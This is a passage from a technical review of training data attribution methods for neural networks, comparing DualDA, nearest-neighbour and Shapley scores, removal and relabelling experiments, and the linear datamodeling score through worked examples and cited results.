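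The main experiments covered three networks, for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and photographs of animals (AwA2), with 2,000 test images each. Yolcu and colleagues compared DualDA with representer points and seven gradient-based methods, all on the same type of processor. DualDA was the fastest on every dataset:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over the fastest influence-function method, including preparation | 175 | 383 | 520 |
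| The same, without preparation | 4,000 | 11,000 | 8,000 |
| Speed-up over the slowest influence-function method, without preparation | 2,400,000 | 4,100,000 | 540,000 |
| Average rank of DualDA across the quality tests | 4th | 2nd | 1st |

The journal version, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025), gives the figures 4,100,000 and 11,000 in its abstract. The larger is relative to a method that took 35 minutes per test image on AwA2, or almost seven weeks for the whole test set. The figures that include preparation are more relevant to someone who wants to explain a few thousand predictions. Representer points share part of the advantage, since the other methods that need preparation took 5 to 735 times as long to prepare as the two stand-in methods. Fitting a support vector machine is hard to parallelize, so it could become a bottleneck with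 very large training sets.

With $C = 0.1$ on AwA2, the top 0.1% of the training images received all the credit. With $C = 0.00001$, DualDA spread the credit slightly more widely than representer points did. Discarding the smallest representer weights is not a good substitute for a sparse fit. When Yolcu and colleagues limited representer points to as many examples as DualDA used, the stand-in's similarity to the network fell rapidly, although less so on CIFAR-10.

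Some of the quality tests favour DualDA. It had a perfect score on AwA2 in the same-class test of Hanawa and colleagues, but that score was almost automatic. The final activations in networks of this type are never negative, so the dot products between them are never negative either, and an image can have positive credit only for its own class. In the merged-class test, no method scored above 0.8 on AwA2, and DualDA came second.

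In a harder test, the researchers added a small box or frame to some training images of one class, so that the network learned to use the mark as a shortcut for recognising that class. They then put the mark on images of other classes and kept those that the network now misclassified. A good method should trace these errors to the marked training images. On AwA2, DualDA did so perfectly, representer points scored 0.2 and the other methods failed almost completely.

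DualDA's success depended heavily on $C$. On MNIST, it failed the shortcut test at all three settings used in the main comparison, but was perfect when $C$ was $10^{-9}$. Yolcu and colleagues suggest that a low $C$ helps because the stand-in includes more of the marked images. A high $C$ worked better for selecting a small training subset that preserves accuracy. When the researchers counted top-three results, they used DualDA's best setting for each test, but someone investigating an unknown fault wouldn't know in advance which setting to use.

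Most methods were reasonably good at finding wrong labels in AwA2, and DualDA was very good, but representer points did badly. This doesn't contradict the test on cars and horses, which used logistic regression. A deep network can memorise a wrong label, and the residual for that example may then be too small to stand out.

XDA then divides each credit among the pixels of the test image and the training image. In one example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a wolf, but a standard pixel-level explanation counted the eyes and snout as evidence against "wolf". The training images with the most negative credit were foxes, and XDA traced their credit to the eyes and snout in both pictures. Wolves with clearly visible faces had positive credit for the same features. The snout therefore counted both for and against "wolf", and the pixel-level explanation showed only the total.

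### Letting the neighbours vote

A nearest-neighbour classifier is an even simpler stand-in. It finds the $k$ training examples closest to the test input and scores each class by the fraction of those examples that belong to it. For images and texts, *WaKA* (Mesana, Bénesse and colleagues, 2024) searches among a neural network's representations instead of the raw inputs.

Removal is easy to calculate for such a classifier. If an example isn't among the $k$ nearest, removing it changes nothing. If it is, the next nearest example takes its place. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th nearest example has the test input's class and 0 otherwise. Removing the $i$-th nearest example then lowers the score for that class by

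$$\frac{m_i - m_{k+1}}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$ on the four-point line, B alone determines the prediction at 2.5. But removing B doesn't change the prediction, because A becomes the nearest neighbour and is in the same class. Removing A doesn't change it either, since B is still there.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, deal with this redundancy. An example's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to the training set, taken over every order in which the full set could be built one example at a time. The values add up to the score of the full training set, so they too divide a prediction exactly.

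For most models, this would require training on every possible subset, of which there are $2^N$ for $N$ examples. Mesana and colleagues present an exact shortcut from earlier work on nearest-neighbour classifiers. It starts with the furthest example, whose value is $v_N = m_N/N$, and works inwards:

$$v_i = v_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{k}\cdot\frac{\min(k,i)}{i}.$$

Most of the computation is sorting the training examples by distance, which takes on the order of $N \log N$ steps. The table shows both calculations for the four-point line, with $k = 1$ and both test points in the positive class.

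| Training point | Removal effect at 2.5 | Shapley value at 2.5 | Removal effect at 0.5 | Shapley value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (+1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/6 |
| B (+3) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C (−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| D (−3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 2.5, A and B share the credit equally, which is reasonable because either is enough for the prediction and removing both would reverse it. At 0.5, C has a negative value because it would cause an error in a training set that contained B but not A. Because Shapley values average over many hypothetical training sets, they don't predict what removing an example from the actual set would do.

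Mesana and colleagues' method, WaKA, also considers the nearest-neighbour classifiers that every subset of the training data would produce. It compares the distribution of their losses on the test input when a given example is in the training data and when it is not. The example's score is the area between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Wasserstein distance. This score also reflects changes that leave the average loss the same. A formula specific to nearest neighbours gives the score without sampling subsets.

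Mesana and colleagues designed WaKA partly to measure the privacy risk that an attacker could find out whether someone's record was in the training set. Across tabular, text and image datasets, an example's effect on its own prediction tracked the success of such attacks better than its contribution to performance on new data did. When the classes were of unequal size, WaKA was also more robust than Shapley values for choosing which examples to remove or add.

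All these calculations are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Whether they apply to the original network depends on how closely the classifier matches it, and agreement on the predicted class isn't enough. On the four-point line, the one-neighbour classifier and the maximum-margin classifier both label 2.5 as positive, but only the maximum-margin classifier's score depends on C.

Imitation is unnecessary if the neighbours are part of the model itself. Some classifiers combine a network's probability with a vote among stored training examples:

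$$p(x) = \mu\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(x) + (1-\mu)\, p_{\text{network}}(x).$$

Deleting a stored example changes the vote immediately, without retraining, but the network's weights still reflect that example. Suppose the logistic model on the line serves as the network, with $k = 3$ and $\mu = 0.5$. At 2.5, the neighbours are B, A and C, and the combined probability of the positive class is 0.80. If B is deleted from the store, D replaces it as a neighbour and the probability falls to 0.63. Refitting the logistic model without B lowers it only slightly more, to 0.62. Most of B's effect here comes through the vote, but that share depends on $\mu$ and on how strongly B shaped the weights.

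### Why a credit is not a removal effect

On the four-point line, the maximum-margin classifier has the score $x$, and its support vectors A and C each have a weight of 0.5. At $x = 2.5$, A and C each contribute 1.25 to the score, and B and D contribute nothing. But retraining without A lowers the score by 1.75, and retraining without C lowers it by 0.75.

Removing A deletes its term from the sum and also changes the rest of the sum. B becomes a support vector, and its credit rises from 0 to 0.94. C's credit falls from 1.25 to 0.31, and the threshold moves from 0 to 1, which adds a constant of −0.5 to the score. The new total is 0.75. The original credits contain no information about which example would replace A, or where that example lies.

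The same score can also be divided exactly among the training examples in several ways. The table shows three for the score of 2.5. The last column uses a logistic stand-in that imitates the score $x$ in the way Yeh and colleagues recommend for trained networks, with a very small penalty.

| Training point | Credit, support vectors | Removal effect, maximum margin | Credit, logistic model fitted to labels | Removal effect, logistic model | Credit, logistic imitation |
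|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (+1) | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| B (+3) | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| C (−1) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| D (−3) | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

B gets no credit in the first division and ties for the most in the last, although the score function is the same. Removing B before fitting the stand-in model would change almost nothing, because the other three points are enough to recover the score $x$. Duplicates cause a similar problem for support vectors. With two copies of A, any split of the 1.25 between them is a valid solution, and removing either copy has no effect.

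Yolcu and colleagues allow for a constant by adding a feature that always equals 1. This divides the threshold among the examples as well, and the credits of A and C become 1.75 and 0.75. These exactly match the effects of removing A and C, but only by coincidence. If B were at +2 instead of +3, all the credits would stay the same, but removing A would lower the score by only 1.17.

They also prove a more general link between credits and influence. If an example's share of the loss shrinks slightly, the score changes at a rate equal to the example's DualDA credit. The loss of a support vector machine is made of straight segments, so away from its corners only the penalty is curved. The representer formula and the influence function therefore agree there. The proof excludes examples exactly on the margin, which Yolcu and colleagues say are few.

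On the four-point line, the proof excludes A and C, the only two examples with any credit. Both meet the margin, so slightly reducing their share of the loss changes nothing and the rate is zero, although the credit is 1.25 and the removal effect is 1.75 or 0.75. The same happens whenever the stand-in separates the training data with no shortfall. All the support vectors then lie exactly on the margin, so the proof covers only examples with zero credit.

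Another objection is that these methods keep the earlier layers fixed. A photograph may have been crucial in making an early layer respond to muzzles but still get no credit because it lies far from the boundary in the final representation. Retraining the whole network without that photograph could change every other example's representation, and the credits would not reflect this.

The usual reply is that the aim is to explain the existing network with its existing representations. Yeh and colleagues rely on this argument when they refuse to retrain. It is a fair answer if the question is which training examples the finished model treats as similar to the test input, but a credit still can't be read as a prediction of what removing the example would do. The reply also doesn't determine which division to use, since all three in the table explain the same finished score. For a few examples,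 one can refit just the last layer without each of them in turn. This gives a true removal effect for that layer and takes far less computation than retraining the network, but it still leaves out each example's effect on the representations.

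## Experiments that remove or relabel training examples

The direct test of an attribution is to remove the training examples that a method identifies, retrain the whole network and check whether the prediction changes. Experimenters usually remove examples in groups, because removing just one may not change the prediction when similar examples remain.

### Removing the nearest neighbours

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, ran this test on nearest neighbours, using a small network for MNIST digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10 photographs. To decide which layer to measure distance in, they first took 1,000 test images from each dataset, found the nearest training image to each at several layers, and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10 the share of matches rose from 0.328 at the first layer to 0.756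 after the main blocks of the network and 0.881 at the last layer. On MNIST it rose from 0.962 to 0.998.

They therefore used the last layer, which appears to compute the class scores, so the search measures how close the outputs are, and much of the agreement results from this choice of layer.

For each of 500 random test images, they removed the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest training images and retrained the network from scratch, which took 2,500 retrainings per dataset. They then did the same for 100 test images with the training images that influence functions ranked highest. These are the percentages of test images whose predicted class changed:

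| Images chosen by | 1 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 15 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, MNIST | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Influence functions, MNIST | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbours, CIFAR-10 | 21.2 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 19.5 |
| Influence functions, CIFAR-10 | 23 | 19 | 22 | 19 | 21 |

When Yadav and Chaudhuri deleted one photograph out of 50,000 and retrained the network, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 predictions changed, and deleting twenty changed no more. These changes are much more likely to come from differences between training runs, which would occur whatever was removed, than from the deletions. Yadav and Chaudhuri compared only one retrained network with the original each time, and they had no runs with nothing removed or with random images removed, so nobody can tell how many of the changes are noise.

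The losses also suggest noise. If the neighbours supported the right answer, removing them should raise the loss on the test image. On CIFAR-10, the average loss fell at all five group sizes, by between 0.08 and 0.53, and the loss fell for about 70% of the test images. For one image it fell by 19, so the original network must have been confidently wrong about it. If the original network was worse than a typical run, every comparison with it would shift in the same direction. Many of the changed predictions may be corrections, because Yadav and Chaudhuri counted changes in either direction and didn't limit the test to images the network had classified correctly.

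The MNIST results are easier to accept. The loss rose slightly on average and almost no predictions changed. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to make up for the missing ones, unless the test image is noisy or an outlier. Point B was redundant on the four-point line for the same reason.

Yadav and Chaudhuri found little difference between neighbours and influence functions, but several features of the comparison weaken this finding. To save computation, they looked for influential images in a sample of only 1,000 training images, which on average contains fewer than one of the 20 most influential images in the whole CIFAR-10 training set. They also froze every layer but the last for influence functions, and used different test images for the two methods. With only 100 test images, the CIFAR-10 percentages for influence functions have a standard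 error of about four points. They attribute the lack of a difference to the small sample of candidates and call for a fuller investigation.

### How many images support a prediction

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) asked how many training images they would have to remove to make a prediction fail. They call the smallest group that does this the prediction's data support. A prediction fails if its margin, here the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class, is below zero when averaged over many retrained networks, so one unlucky run isn't enough.

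Nobody can try every possible group, so the search needs a ranking to guide it. Ilyas and colleagues took theirs from a datamodel, a linear function that predicts the margin from the list of training examples present, and so assumes additivity. To fit the datamodels for CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set, which is about 60 days of work for a single A100 processor. The search then goes as follows:

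1. Rank the training images by their weight in the datamodel for the test image.
2. Remove the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, and retrain 20 networks for each group.
3. Estimate the group size at which the average margin reaches zero.
4. Add 20% to that size, remove the larger group and retrain once more as a check.

Without the extra 20%, the retrained networks misclassified 67% of the test images in the check, compared with 92% when Ilyas and colleagues included it.

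The search covered 300 test images. For about half of them, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. These numbers are upper bounds, since a better ranking might produce a smaller group. Retraining noise can't explain these results, because removing up to 2,560 random images with zero weight in the datamodel had a negligible effect.

Ilyas and colleagues ran the same search with rankings based on distance between representations, influence functions, TracIn and a random order of images from the test image's class, and all four did much worse. Even with the best of them, changing 20% of the predictions meant removing more than 600 images, compared with 40 for datamodels. Of the four, TracIn lowered the margin the most, followed by distance between representations. Averaging the distance rankings of 1,000 networks instead of using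 one didn't help, so the poor result for neighbours in this test doesn't come from the quirks of a single training run.

The choice of neighbours may partly explain this. The search by distance seems to have included images of every class, although removing a similar image from another class could strengthen the prediction. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) searched only within the test image's class, which worked better than searching all classes. They took representations from a separate network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs without labels. For each test image, they also trained a linear classifier to separate it from all the training images of its class, and ranked those images by the classifier's score.

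Removing up to 1,280 of these neighbours for each of 100 test images changed 55% of the predictions. Removing examples selected by datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks changed 31%, and removing those selected by TRAK with 20 networks changed 28%. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks did better than the neighbours.

This result fits poorly with the idea of a neighbourhood in decision space. The groups found using representations from a network trained as a classifier were worse than those found using most of the representations learned without labels, even though the former should be closer to how such a classifier decides. Representations from networks trained on a different set of photographs also did very well. The classifier's representations may have done worse because a classifier learns to give all the images of a class similar representations, so distances within the class carry little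 information. Gradient cosines, which do use the classifier, worked better than Singla and colleagues' own neighbours for predictions that fail after fewer than 200 removals.

The largest groups removed in these experiments contain 1,280 images, about a quarter of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class. Removing that many images from a class could change a borderline prediction regardless of which ones were chosen. A high percentage of changed predictions after 1,280 removals is therefore weaker evidence that the chosen images mattered than the same percentage after 40 removals.

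### Smallest sets for logistic regression

The search is much easier for logistic regression, where training has a single solution and refitting adds almost no noise. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used it to classify texts in five datasets, representing each text by its word counts or by its representation in the language model BERT. Their basic method needs no retraining until the end:

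1. Use an influence function to estimate how much removing each training text would change the predicted probability.
2. Sort the texts so that those whose removal would push hardest towards the other class come first.
3. Add up the estimated changes until the total carries the probability across the threshold, usually 0.5.
4. Remove those texts and refit the model to check that the prediction changes.

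A refined version approximately updates the model as if the chosen texts had been removed, estimates the influences again and looks for a smaller set within the first. For movie reviews represented by word counts, this reduced the average set from 247 texts to 151, out of 6,920. But removing the smaller sets changed predictions slightly less often. With BERT representations of the reviews, it changed 72% of all test predictions, compared with 76% for the larger sets.

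Some sets contained a single text. The model rated one favourable review as negative because of one unfavourable training review that also mentioned sex and drugs. A similarity search might have found that review. In another case, the model did not give an "A" to a student essay about a cyclist, and removing one training essay about the mood of a memoir would have changed the grade. Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that people could contest decisions by arguing that the texts in such sets are mislabelled or irrelevant.

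They also compared rankings by removing between 50 and 3,000 top-ranked movie reviews and refitting the model. Choosing reviews by their influence estimate changed the predicted probabilities more than choosing them by three similarity measures, by other gradient-based scores or at random. However, they averaged the absolute change, so changes in the wrong direction counted as much in a ranking's favour as changes in the right direction.

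*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) adapts the basic method to change labels instead of removing examples. For word-count models, the table shows the percentage of test texts for which each method proposed a set of training examples and the percentage whose prediction changed after refitting. The removal figures are for the refined version.

| Dataset | Removal set proposed | Changed by removal | Relabelling set proposed | Changed by relabelling |
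|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| Student essays | 12 | 11 | 77 | 40 |
| Hate speech | 67 | 60 | 99 | 87 |
| Tweets | 99 | 91 | 100 | 75 |

Relabelling sets exist for more predictions, but the method's estimates are less reliable. For student essays, only about half of the proposed sets worked.

The relabelling sets were much smaller than the removal sets. On the same test inputs, they averaged 67 examples against 440 for loan applications, 139 against 637 for movie reviews, and 49 against 412 for hate speech. Neural networks show a similar gap. Ilyas and colleagues found that relabelling 35 well-chosen images was enough to change half of the CIFAR-10 predictions.

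### Why relabelling takes fewer examples

Removing an example withdraws its support for the prediction, while relabelling it also adds support for the other class. For logistic regression, the influence function shows how much stronger this is. An example with label $y$ and score $s$ pulls on the parameters in proportion to its residual, $\sigma(-ys)$, and removal takes that pull away. With the opposite label, the same example would pull the other way with a residual of $\sigma(ys)$. The total change from relabelling is therefore proportional to

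$$\sigma(-ys) + \sigma(ys) = 1.$$

If the model fits an example so well that its residual is only 0.05, removing the example has almost no effect, but relabelling it has an estimated effect 20 times as large.

In the logistic model on the four-point line, B has a residual of 0.047. Removing B lowers the score at 2.5 only to 2.29, while relabelling it lowers the score to 0.44. Relabelling therefore has about ten times the effect of removal, less than the estimate of 21 times, because relabelling one point in four is a large change. Relabelling both B and D lowers the score to about −0.9 and changes the prediction. No removal can change the prediction, because every correctly labelled point that remains still favours a positive weight. So no removal set exists here, and the same may be true of some of the essays for which the method proposed no set.

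The formula for relabelling no longer contains the residual, only the curvature-adjusted similarity between the training example and the test input, with a sign for the label. Relabelling experiments should therefore favour similarity searches more than removal experiments do. This fits the results of Singla and colleagues. Relabelling fewer than 30 of the neighbours found by their similarity search changed 47% of the predictions, against 50% for the 300,000-network datamodels, although the datamodels were clearly better at removal. The formula applies only to logistic regression, so for networks this explanation is a conjecture.

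It also means a relabelling set doesn't show which examples support the current prediction. Even if the model would fit an example equally well without training on it, giving that example a wrong label can strongly affect the prediction. Relabelling is therefore a natural test of how easily an attacker could corrupt a prediction, while removal tests attribution more directly.

Yang, Xu and Yu propose relabelling as a way to find existing label errors with less inspection. They gave 30% of the training examples wrong labels and studied the test inputs that the model then misclassified. Relabelling sets were smaller than removal sets in all three datasets, but did not consistently contain a higher share of wrong labels. In the loan data, about a third of the examples in the relabelling sets had wrong labels, hardly more than in the training set as a whole, compared with 63% in the removal sets.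 In the hate speech data, the shares were 87% in the relabelling sets and 83% in the removal sets.

A test with planted bias worked better. Yang, Xu and Yu gave 40% of loan applicants an arbitrary tag and relabelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with that tag as defaulters. When the model misclassified an applicant with the tag, an average of 60% of the relabelling set came from the corrupted examples, compared with 23% for other misclassified applicants.

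### Set size and confidence

Two predictions made with the same confidence can need removal sets of different sizes, because confidence depends on the score and the size of a removal set depends on how many training examples keep the score where it is. Under the maximum-margin rule, the test point at 0.5 on the four-point line has a score of 0.5, and removing A changes its class. If the training set contained ten copies of A, the score would still be 0.5, but changing the prediction would require removing all ten.

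In practice the two measures are correlated, since a prediction near the threshold usually takes a smaller change to reverse. But both papers on text classification found high-confidence predictions that a small set could reverse. Set size can also reveal damage that accuracy does not show. When Yang, Xu and Yu raised the share of wrong training labels from 0 to 30%, accuracy barely fell, but the average relabelling set became noticeably smaller.

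A small set is more informative than a large one because it proves that the prediction is fragile, provided refitting confirms the change. A large set may mean only that the search missed a smaller one. Yang, Jain and Wallace also point out that several different sets may each reverse the same prediction, and that when training is random, the set may depend on the seed. If A had an exact copy, for example, a search for sets would find the pair, which leave-one-out influence misses. The search could not determine which copy was responsible, and examples outside the set it found might still be relevant.

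### Removal experiments since 2025

Tailor and colleagues, whose attribution method measures how much uncertainty a group of examples removes, ran one of the more careful recent comparisons. They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing), and RTE, a language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each test input, every method, including random selection, had to choose its group from training examples of the same class, so the random groups served as a same-class control. Each method removed the same number of examples, between 200 and 1,200 on CIFAR-10. The retrained network started from the same initial parameters as the original and was trained on the data in the same order, and they repeated the experiment with five seeds.

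Removing the examples chosen by Tailor and colleagues' new methods caused the most errors on both sets of photographs, although TRAK came close on CIFAR-10. On RTE, influence functions tended to cause the most errors when the removed groups were small. Similarity of representations was never the strongest of the existing methods. The comparison slightly favoured the new methods, because Tailor and colleagues tuned one of their settings to maximise the change in margin after removal. They also stopped testing an input once a retrained network had misclassified it. An error caused by chance at 200 removals therefore also counted at every larger size, which inflates the totals for all methods, including random choice.

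Similarity did far better in another of their tests. They added a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs and changed the labels, so that the network misclassified any photograph with the pattern. For each test photograph with the pattern, 50 of the altered training photographs were relevant. The 50 nearest by representation included 98.5% of them. Influence functions found 5.8% and TRAK 0.9%, no better than chance. The pattern gives these photographs a strong common feature, which a similarity search detects. An ordinary prediction may depend on many examples with no such feature in common, so a method that finds planted images may not find the examples whose removal would change an ordinary prediction.

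Smaller tests on generative models favour attribution methods over simple similarity. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes a test that plants false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. The test removes the ten top-ranked examples for each subject and retrains the model. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler baselines had. The results average over five rounds of generated answers, but not over separate training runs.

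*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a visual example from an image generator. The generator still produced a car after retraining without randomly chosen images, or without those most similar according to CLIP, a separate model that represents images as vectors. After retraining without the images chosen by the paper's own method or a gradient-based one, the same random seed produced a mixture of a car and a horse. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

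### What a fair test needs

Three of these experiments removed neighbours found in a classifier's own representations and compared them with other rankings. They differ in how well they can separate the effect of the chosen examples from everything else. These are the details for CIFAR-10:

| | Yadav and Chaudhuri | Ilyas and colleagues | Tailor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 1 to 20 | 10 to 1,280 | 200 to 1,200 |
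| Same test images for every ranking | No | Only 100 of the 300 | Yes |
| Random same-class groups | No | Yes | Yes |
| Networks retrained per group | 1 | 20 for datamodels, 10 for other rankings | 1 in each of five repeats |

A fair test would use the same test images for every method, all of which the network classifies correctly in most ordinary runs. Each method would choose from the same candidate training examples and remove the same number of them. The test should include removals of small groups, because removing large ones changes the balance of the classes.

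Each group then needs several retrained networks, with the same seeds for every method. Some runs should remove nothing, to measure the noise, and others should remove random examples of the test image's class, to measure the effect of having fewer examples of that class. The main result should be the average change in margin, because counting only changed predictions discards most of the information and lets borderline images dominate the result.

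None of the three experiments included a control group of random training examples from the same class, with similar residuals but far from the test image. Adding one would help test claims about neighbourhoods. Examples near the decision boundary tend to influence many predictions at once, and the control would show whether closeness to a particular test image adds to their influence on its prediction.

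Such a test is practical for small networks. With 100 test images, three group sizes, ten seeds and four kinds of group (neighbours, a gradient-based ranking and the two random controls), it would require retraining the network 12,000 times. Ilyas and colleagues needed 17 seconds to train a network on half of CIFAR-10. If training on the full set takes twice as long, the test would occupy one processor for about five days.

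A stronger ranking to compare with the neighbours would also help. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), methods that scale to large models often predict the effect of removals poorly in neural networks. Differentiating a prediction through the entire training run is more exact, but needs a separate run for every prediction. Chen and colleagues use a small number of such runs to estimate the influences on many predictions. If neighbours did nearly as well in a removal test as a ranking based on these estimates, and much better than both random controls, that would be good evidence that the prediction depends partly on them.

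## Which non-linear effects each method captures

The removal tests changed whole groups of training examples, whereas most attribution methods give each example its own score. Adding those scores up is safe only if the effects of training data are roughly linear. Pang and colleagues say that neighbour space retrieval captures non-linear relationships, but "non-linear" could refer to at least three things:

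1. The decision boundary may be curved in the space of inputs.
2. A prediction may respond to one training example's weight along a curve, so that removing the example has a different effect from what a small reduction in its weight suggests.
3. Examples may interact, so that removing two of them together has a different effect from the sum of the two separate removals.

A curved boundary is a property of a single trained model. The other two effects concern how the model would change if the training data changed, and either can occur even when the boundary is straight.

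### Curved boundaries

Any similarity search that uses a late layer reflects a curved boundary, because the network has already applied most of its non-linear steps by then. For example, the score of the one-input network from earlier is positive only for inputs between 0.5 and 3.5. No linear function of the input can do this, but the score is a weighted sum of two activations plus a constant.

Gradient-based methods can also capture curved boundaries. *TRAK* replaces the network with a linear model, but that model's features are gradients, which vary non-linearly with the input. A nearest-neighbour classifier can produce a curved boundary even from raw inputs. Curved boundaries therefore don't distinguish decision-space neighbourhoods from other methods.

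### The weight of one example

For the other two effects, it helps to give every training example a weight, with 1 for an example that is fully present and 0 for one that is absent. If $d_i$ is the amount of weight taken away from example $i$, the output $f$ for a test input is approximately

$$f(d) \approx f(0) - \sum_i g_i d_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii} d_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij} d_i d_j.$$

Here $g_i$ is the first derivative of the output with respect to the weight of example $i$. The second derivatives $h_{ii}$ describe the curved response to a single example, and $h_{ij}$ describe interactions between pairs. Influence functions keep only $g_i$. A ranking of neighbours contains none of these derivatives, although its order may happen to resemble that of the $g_i$.

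A prediction can depend on a single example's weight in a strongly non-linear way. In the logistic model on the four-point line, with the extra point E at +5 mislabelled as negative, the score at 2.5 is 0.32 when E has full weight. Halving E's weight raises the score to 0.86, and removing E raises it to 2.5, so removing the second half of the weight has about three times the effect of removing the first. An influence function uses only the slope at full weight, so it predicts a rise of 0.72 instead of the actual 2.18. As E loses weight, its residual grows because the model fits it worse, and the curvature of the loss falls, so each further reduction moves the model more.

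The maximum-margin classifier is a more extreme case. On the original four points, A holds the threshold in place as long as it has any weight, so reducing its weight slightly doesn't change the score at 0.5, but removing A lowers that score by 0.75. Leave-one-out retraining gets both cases right because it removes the whole example, but it removes only one example at a time.

### Two copies of A

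Under the maximum-margin rule, two copies of A each have a leave-one-out influence of zero, so their influences sum to zero. But removing both copies moves the threshold to 1 and flips the prediction at 0.5.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for redundant data that fits this case. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 when the respective copy is present and 0 when it is absent, the score at 0.5 is

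$$-0.25 + 0.75\,(z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2).$$

The product $z_1 z_2$ is the interaction, which no sum of separate scores can represent. Fitting a linear model to the four possible combinations of copies gives the best additive approximation, in which each copy has a score of 0.375.

| Copies of A in the training set | Actual score at 0.5 | Predicted from leave-one-out scores | Predicted by the linear fit |
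|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Neither | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.06 |

The linear fit correctly predicts that removing both copies lowers the score by 0.75 and flips the prediction. But removing only one copy changes nothing, and the fit predicts a fall of 0.375. Adding a fixed score for each copy can't give the right answer in both cases. The search for small flipping sets also adds up separate estimates, which is one reason to refit the model before trusting a set.

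Adding up the individual effects of redundant examples can overstate or understate their joint effect, depending on the starting point. Starting from the full training set, the sum for the two copies is too small. Starting from B, C and D alone, adding either copy alone raises the score by 0.75, so the sum is 1.5, but adding both raises it by only 0.75. This reconciles two statements that seem to conflict. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that removing a group of related examples generally has a larger effect than the sum of the individual influences, while Tailor and colleagues say that additive scores over-count near-duplicates.

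Examples can also be useful only in combination. If a model needs three facts to answer a question, it can no longer answer when any one of them is removed. Each fact's leave-one-out influence then equals the whole effect, so adding the three scores counts that effect three times.

Redundancy is a particular problem for neighbour lists because the nearest neighbours in the same class are the examples most likely to substitute for one another. Adding up individual effects is least reliable for groups like this. Neighbour methods can account for redundancy by evaluating subsets, as Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier do, but the results apply only to that classifier, not to the model it stands in for.

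### What the linear datamodeling score rewards

The retraining test on random subsets, mentioned earlier, has become the standard test of attribution methods. *TRAK* introduced it under the name linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For one test input, it works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, such as half the full set.
2. Train a model on each subset, or several models with different seeds, and record the output for the test input.
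3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the recorded outputs.

The LDS is the average of these correlations over many test inputs, and a value of 1 means that the sums rank the subsets in exactly the right order. The LDS adds the scores because nearly all attribution methods already imply additivity. *TRAK* points out that a first-order expansion in the examples' weights is equivalent to assuming additivity. The software library *Bergson* (2026) makes the same working assumption, that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. *RL-IF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, describes the LDS as a measure of how well attribution scores work as a linear proxy for the influence of groups.

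Because the LDS uses ranks, it depends on the order of the effects and not their size. If the two copies of A have equal positive scores, the rank correlation over the four combinations of copies in the table is 0.82, whether each score is 0.375 or 0.001. Leave-one-out scores of zero can't rank the combinations. The LDS therefore favours scores that reflect an example's average effect across many training sets over scores that are exact for the full set.

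The test may also miss the failures that matter most. A random half of the training data omits both copies of a duplicated example about a quarter of the time, but it omits all ten copies of an example only about once in 1,000 draws. If each subset omits 1% of the data, both copies of a pair are omitted only once in 10,000 draws. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about the effect of deleting a whole cluster of near-duplicates.

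Differences between training runs also lower the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that when $R$ training runs are averaged per subset, training noise divides the ordinary correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance from training noise divided by the variance from the choice of subset. They estimated a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.19 for BERT on a language task. With the usual five runs, a perfect method would reach about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on the language task. Scores are therefore hard to compare across tasks, or across papers that used different numbers of runs.

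Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise, using as few as two runs per subset. A second correction, for the bias from using a limited number of subsets, made 32 subsets as informative as 96. Both corrections make the test more accurate, but it still tests only sums.

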